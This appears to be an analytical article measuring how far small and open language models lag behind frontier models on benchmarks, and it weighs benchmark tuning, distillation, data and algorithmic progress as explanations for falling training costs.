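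### Turning a score into a lag

The simplest method is to take a score that a frontier model reached and find when a small model first reached it. For example, in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini was the first frontier model to pass 55% on GPQA-Diamond, in September 2024. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the first model with about 14 billion parameters or fewer to do so, in December 2024. At that score, small models lagged by 3 months.

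Another method fits one trend line to the best frontier scores over time and another to the best small-model scores, then measures how far apart the lines are in months. When the lines are roughly parallel,

lag = gap in score / frontier's gain per month

A small model that is 10 points behind the frontier on a test where the frontier gains 2 points a month lags by 5 months. On another test where the frontier gains half a point a month, the same gap would be a lag of 20 months. A long lag can therefore result from slow progress at the frontier rather than from an especially weak small model.

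### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI used trend lines to measure how far small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the frontier. Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 trailed by 6 to 12 months. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

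Some of the models in this comparison were not small. Epoch calculated how many parameters would fit in a card's memory after compression, and set the limit at 28 billion for one generation of cards and 40 billion for the next. Many of the strongest models it found had between 20 and 33 billion parameters, about ten times as many as VibeThinker-3B. The calculation allowed for only 8,000 tokens of text at a time. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens, which would lower the 40-billion limit to about 25 billion by the same calculation.

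The lag also depended on the measure. The table gives Epoch's average lag for each measure, with Phi-4 as an individual case. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks. LM Arena rates models using people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

| Measure | Average lag (months) | Phi-4's score | First frontier model listed with at least that score | Phi-4's lag |
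|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 | 57.5 | o1-mini, September 2024 (60) | 3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 | 71 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (74) | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 | 28 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (30) | 7 months |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 | 1,258 | GPT-4, June 2023 (1,275) | at least 18 months |

Phi-4 scored almost twice as high as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond (57.5% against 31%), yet Arena voters preferred GPT-4. Their votes reflect taste as well as ability, although Epoch used ratings that adjust for style. Arena users also choose their own questions, which makes it harder to prepare a model for them. One would expect the long lag on Arena if part of Phi-4's progress was specific to benchmarks.

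A smaller model can be even more uneven across benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, 11 months after a frontier model reached that score. It scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, at least 17 months after a frontier model did.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's studies to the end of October 2026, contains no newer estimate for consumer graphics cards. The newer figures are for open models of any size, most of which are far too big for one card. Epoch AI put their average lag on its combined capability index at 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026.

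*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that runs on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best such model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, doubling every 10.7 months. The article describes this as intelligence doubling, but the index is an average of test results, and twice the score does not mean twice the intelligence. The first of these models had 70 billion parameters, so the rise is little evidence of progress in small models.

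### VibeThinker-3B and o3

OpenAI's o3 was one of the most capable models available when it was released in April 2025, 14 months before VibeThinker-3B. Xu and colleagues list scores for both models on nine tests. VibeThinker leads on seven, including both tests of instruction following, and trails on two.

The table shows six of the nine tests. The fourth column lists the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high as VibeThinker, based on scores from Xu and colleagues' report and Epoch's data. BruMO is another student mathematics contest.

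| Test | VibeThinker-3B (%) | o3 (%) | Earliest frontier model at VibeThinker's level | VibeThinker's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 61.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (83.1) | 7 months |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 75.8 | GPT-5, August 2025 (84.5) | 10 months |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 77.5 | Grok 4, July 2025 (90.0) | 11 months |
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8 | 95.8 | o3, April 2025 (95.8) | 14 months |
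| OJBench | 38.6 | 25.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (38.9) | 15 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 83.3 | o1, December 2024 (75.0) | 18 months |

Whether VibeThinker has caught up with o3 depends on the test. It leads by almost 12 points on HMMT 2025 and trails by 13 on GPQA-Diamond. Taken alone, its mathematics and coding scores would suggest that 3 billion parameters are now enough to match the frontier of early 2025, but its science score is still below that of o1, which is four months older than o3.

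The 12-point lead on HMMT is less certain than the leads on IMO-AnswerBench and GPQA-Diamond, because HMMT has only about 30 problems and the lead amounts to three or four of them. The other two benchmarks have far more questions, and the leads on them are roughly five and three standard errors, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

How VibeThinker compares with the frontier of early 2025 also depends on which frontier model is chosen. On OJBench, it beats o3 by 13 points but scores slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released three weeks before o3. The lag behind Gemini is 15 months, or 12 if Gemini's score comes from the June 2025 update.

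A tiny difference in score can also change a lag by months. GPT-5 scored 76.0% on IMO-AnswerBench in Xu and colleagues' table, 0.4 points below VibeThinker. Counting the two scores as a tie would lengthen VibeThinker's lag on the test from 7 months to 10.

Timing favours VibeThinker, the newer model, in this comparison. IMO-AnswerBench appeared about seven months after o3, so OpenAI could not have prepared o3 for it. Weibo could choose its training questions knowing which tests other developers were reporting. That could have made VibeThinker more familiar with the type of question, even if Weibo did not train on the test questions themselves.

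### Public and private tests

If developers tune their models to the tests they can see, lags should be longer on tests they can't see. In 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, by about 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

These figures come from about 110 cases in which an open model passed a score threshold that a closed model had passed earlier. On most of the tests, the thresholds were 5 points apart. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so the lag for each of those thresholds was 4.3 months.

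Few benchmarks test every model, which can distort the result. The count therefore excludes a threshold if an important model that was not tested would probably have passed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 initially decided which thresholds to exclude, and people overruled some of its decisions. The method also ignores thresholds that no open model has passed yet, so it measures the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. It does not predict how long open models will take to match today's closed models.

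Tuning to public tests is a natural explanation for the difference, but others are possible. The two groups contain different kinds of tests. All three tests classed as reasoning are private, for example, so open models might be worse at that kind of problem. Testers also try to keep private questions secret by running Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. If a host sets a model up badly, the model will score below its actual ability.

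Some of the private tests are not completely private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send their questions to companies' servers to test closed models. Either kind of access could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer than it was. Many scores on older public tests, such as GSM8K and MMLU, come from the models' developers, who used different prompts and settings.

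A cleaner test would compare public and private questions of the same type and difficulty, as GSM1k did with GSM8K. Until someone does this for current models, the gap between 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months suggests tuning but does not measure it.

Two of Epoch's newer results fit the same pattern. Open models trailed by about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity, compared with 4 months on Epoch's general index. Developers probably spend less effort preparing models for furniture assembly than for mathematics. But open models could also be weaker at vision and cybersecurity.

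Sources even disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. In the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same look-back method on the Artificial Analysis index alone, and finds that the gap peaked at almost 10 months in December 2024 and narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. That peak comes from DeepSeek V3, which was released only a few weeks before R1, so a small change in the starting date can reverse the apparent trend.

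None of these figures is for small models alone. If the lag of models that run on one graphics card also doubled on private tests, it would be one to two years instead of 6 to 12 months. That is only a guess, but Epoch's warning about small models suggests that the gap between public and private tests would be at least as large for them.

### How fast training gets cheaper

A related measurement, which also includes small models, keeps the score fixed and tracks how much computation developers need to reach it. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, the method uses every model that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how quickly the required computation fell. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

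By this method, the computation needed at the median level fell by a factor of 16 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. An average that gives more weight to the better-documented levels is 57. Earlier work on pre-training alone had suggested a factor of about 3.

The individual lines range from a factor of 2 a year at one level to about 30,000 a year at another. Each line runs through only a handful of models, so one odd model can make it far too steep. Ho considers the most extreme results obvious outliers and trusts the median more.

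One of the steeper lines depends on a very small model. Among models with usable estimates of training computation, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was the first to score at least 25 on the index, in July 2024. A year later, LG released a 1.2-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 that also passed 25. The line for that level falls by a factor of 210 a year.

The two models are unlikely to be equally capable in general. If Li's results on factual recall apply, a model with 1.2 billion parameters can hold only a small fraction of the facts stored in a 405-billion-parameter model. EXAONE 4.0 can also reason at length before it answers, which Llama 3.1 was not trained to do. The comparison therefore shows how small a model could reach that score in 2025, not that such a model could match everything Llama 3.1 could do.

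One objection to the overall estimate was that it depended on Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation relative to their results. Removing both models lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the objection mostly fails.

A more serious objection is that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that test questions spread further across the web every year. The index also includes recent tests of tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving older and newer models equal practice removed much of the newer models' advantage, which lends this objection some support. Better preparation for the tests must account for part of the factor of 16 or 60, though nobody knows how much.

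Ho thinks tuning makes the estimates only slightly too high, because models generalise to some extent. His best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

### Distillation, data or algorithms

For small models, the cause of this fall matters more than its exact speed. A better training algorithm should help in every subject, while distillation and better data help mostly in the subjects that the teacher model or the data covers.

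The case for distillation is that every new frontier model is also a better teacher. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. But the 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which distillation requires.

Distillation can explain why small models keep passing old frontier scores, and not only a single jump, though it can't explain why the frontier itself advances. Even if small models improve no faster than large ones once every developer uses distillation, they would still improve for as long as their teachers did. A 14-billion-parameter student of a 2026 frontier model should be better than a student of the same size taught by a 2024 one, even if the distillation method has not changed.

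One argument for crediting better data is that model designs have changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Llama 2, which is two years older, but does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, much of it close to what the benchmarks test. Developers also pay heavily for such data. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

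If this account is right, much of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from training on the right material. Qwen3 would probably do worse than Llama 2 on obscure web pages from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that. Ho agrees that data probably accounts for much of the progress, but he is not sure it accounts for enough, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data and still found very fast improvement.

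Researchers could settle part of this question by training four models with equal computation, one for each combination of 2022 or 2025 methods with 2022 or 2025 data. If the model with 2022 methods and 2025 data scored close to the model with 2025 methods and data, data would be the main cause of the improvement.

The best evidence on algorithms alone comes from a public contest in which programmers try to train a very small language model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, everyone uses the same data, and training stops when the model predicts held-out text to a set accuracy. The contest records and earlier reproductions of OpenAI's GPT-2 together imply that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Including the gains from better data and better use of it raises the factor to about 2.2.

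Over two years, an efficiency gain of 1.6 times a year cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 2.6, while a gain of 16 times a year cuts it by a factor of 256. On these figures, better pre-training algorithms would leave a factor of about 100 unexplained. The comparison is rough because the contest measures text prediction, not test scores, and includes no reinforcement learning. Some of the techniques that win it also don't work on bigger models.

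Improvements in algorithms may also favour large models. Ho discusses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the modern Transformer with an older kind of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern continues with more computation, part of the measured progress comes from using the same few inventions at a larger scale, and a developer with a small budget would benefit less.

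These explanations also overlap. Training a small model on worked solutions written by teacher models, as Weibo did with VibeThinker-3B, is both distillation and better data. RLVR is a new training method, but it also depends on data, because it needs questions whose answers a program can check. For small models, distillation and data are the more plausible main causes, because developers of these models rely heavily on both. If they are the main causes, the subjects in the training material largely determine where a small model catches up.

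### Scale at the frontier, technique in small models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and estimates of training computation for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They then fitted the equation

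ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, C is the training computation, and a is a constant. The "period" term covers progress that all developers share, and the "developer" term covers what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

Models from the last period had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first. Shared progress over roughly a year and a half thus had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much computation (10 to the power of 0.69 / 0.79). Differences between companies were larger. Microsoft, which makes the Phi models, got as much from its computation as a typical small developer would get from about 60 times the amount.

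Scale mattered most at the frontier. Training computation grew almost 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which was enough to account for the whole improvement. The figure for GPT-4.5's training computation is an outside estimate, but scale remained the main cause when Mertens and colleagues removed such estimates.

Small models improved while using less computation. Mertens and colleagues looked for the model that reached a corrected score of at least 15% with the least computation. Google's Flan-UL2 had scored 16.6%. NVIDIA's Minitron, with 4 billion parameters, later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's computation. On the equation's scale, the drop in computation should have lowered performance by 1.4, but shared progress added 0.7 and NVIDIA's own techniques added 0.8.

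Distillation probably explains much of NVIDIA's part. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then distilling from it. The computation credited to Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens of training, against 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B, but it appears to leave out the larger model's training.

The developer term could reflect either better training or better preparation for the test. A company that trains on many multiple-choice questions will look efficient on MMLU-Pro whether or not its models are more capable. Microsoft's very high figure therefore deserves some caution, since Phi-4 did much worse in LM Arena than its benchmark scores would suggest.

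Mertens and colleagues found some evidence of such preparation when they repeated the analysis on the hardest level of MATH. After allowing for computation, date and developer, they found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on MATH. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Such targeting would produce the same uneven pattern as VibeThinker's lags, but one cannot tell from this analysis whether specialised training gave the models real mathematical skill or practice on the type of question.

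### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a small model and an old frontier model needs tests that neither developer prepared for. Some of these tests should have unfamiliar formats, because even new contests favour a model that was trained on contest problems. Giving both models the same training would be better still, but outsiders usually cannot freely train a closed model such as o3. Including a few worked examples in the prompt is a weaker substitute that works for any model.

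A fair comparison also requires giving the models equal time to reason. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, beat the older Qwen2.5-72B on the Artificial Analysis index after training with about a tenth of the computation. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, so some of the computation saved in training was used in answering instead.

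Equal time can mean letting both models write until more tokens no longer help, which suits a comparison of ability, or spending the same amount on each model per question, which suits a comparison of value for money. Equal spending would give a 3-billion-parameter model many more tokens than a large one.

Finally, the comparison should cover several domains, including some that the small model's developer did not train for, and report a separate lag for each. VibeThinker's six lags average about a year, but adding more mathematics contests would shorten that average. Adding tests of long documents and ordinary office tasks would be more informative.

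Testers would also have to run the old model again on the new questions, which is impossible once its developer withdraws it. They could instead use an open model from the same period, such as DeepSeek's updated R1, which came out in May 2025, a month after o3, and can still be downloaded. In Xu and colleagues' tables, VibeThinker scores higher than R1 on all six mathematics and coding tests with results for both models, but 11 points lower on GPQA-Diamond.
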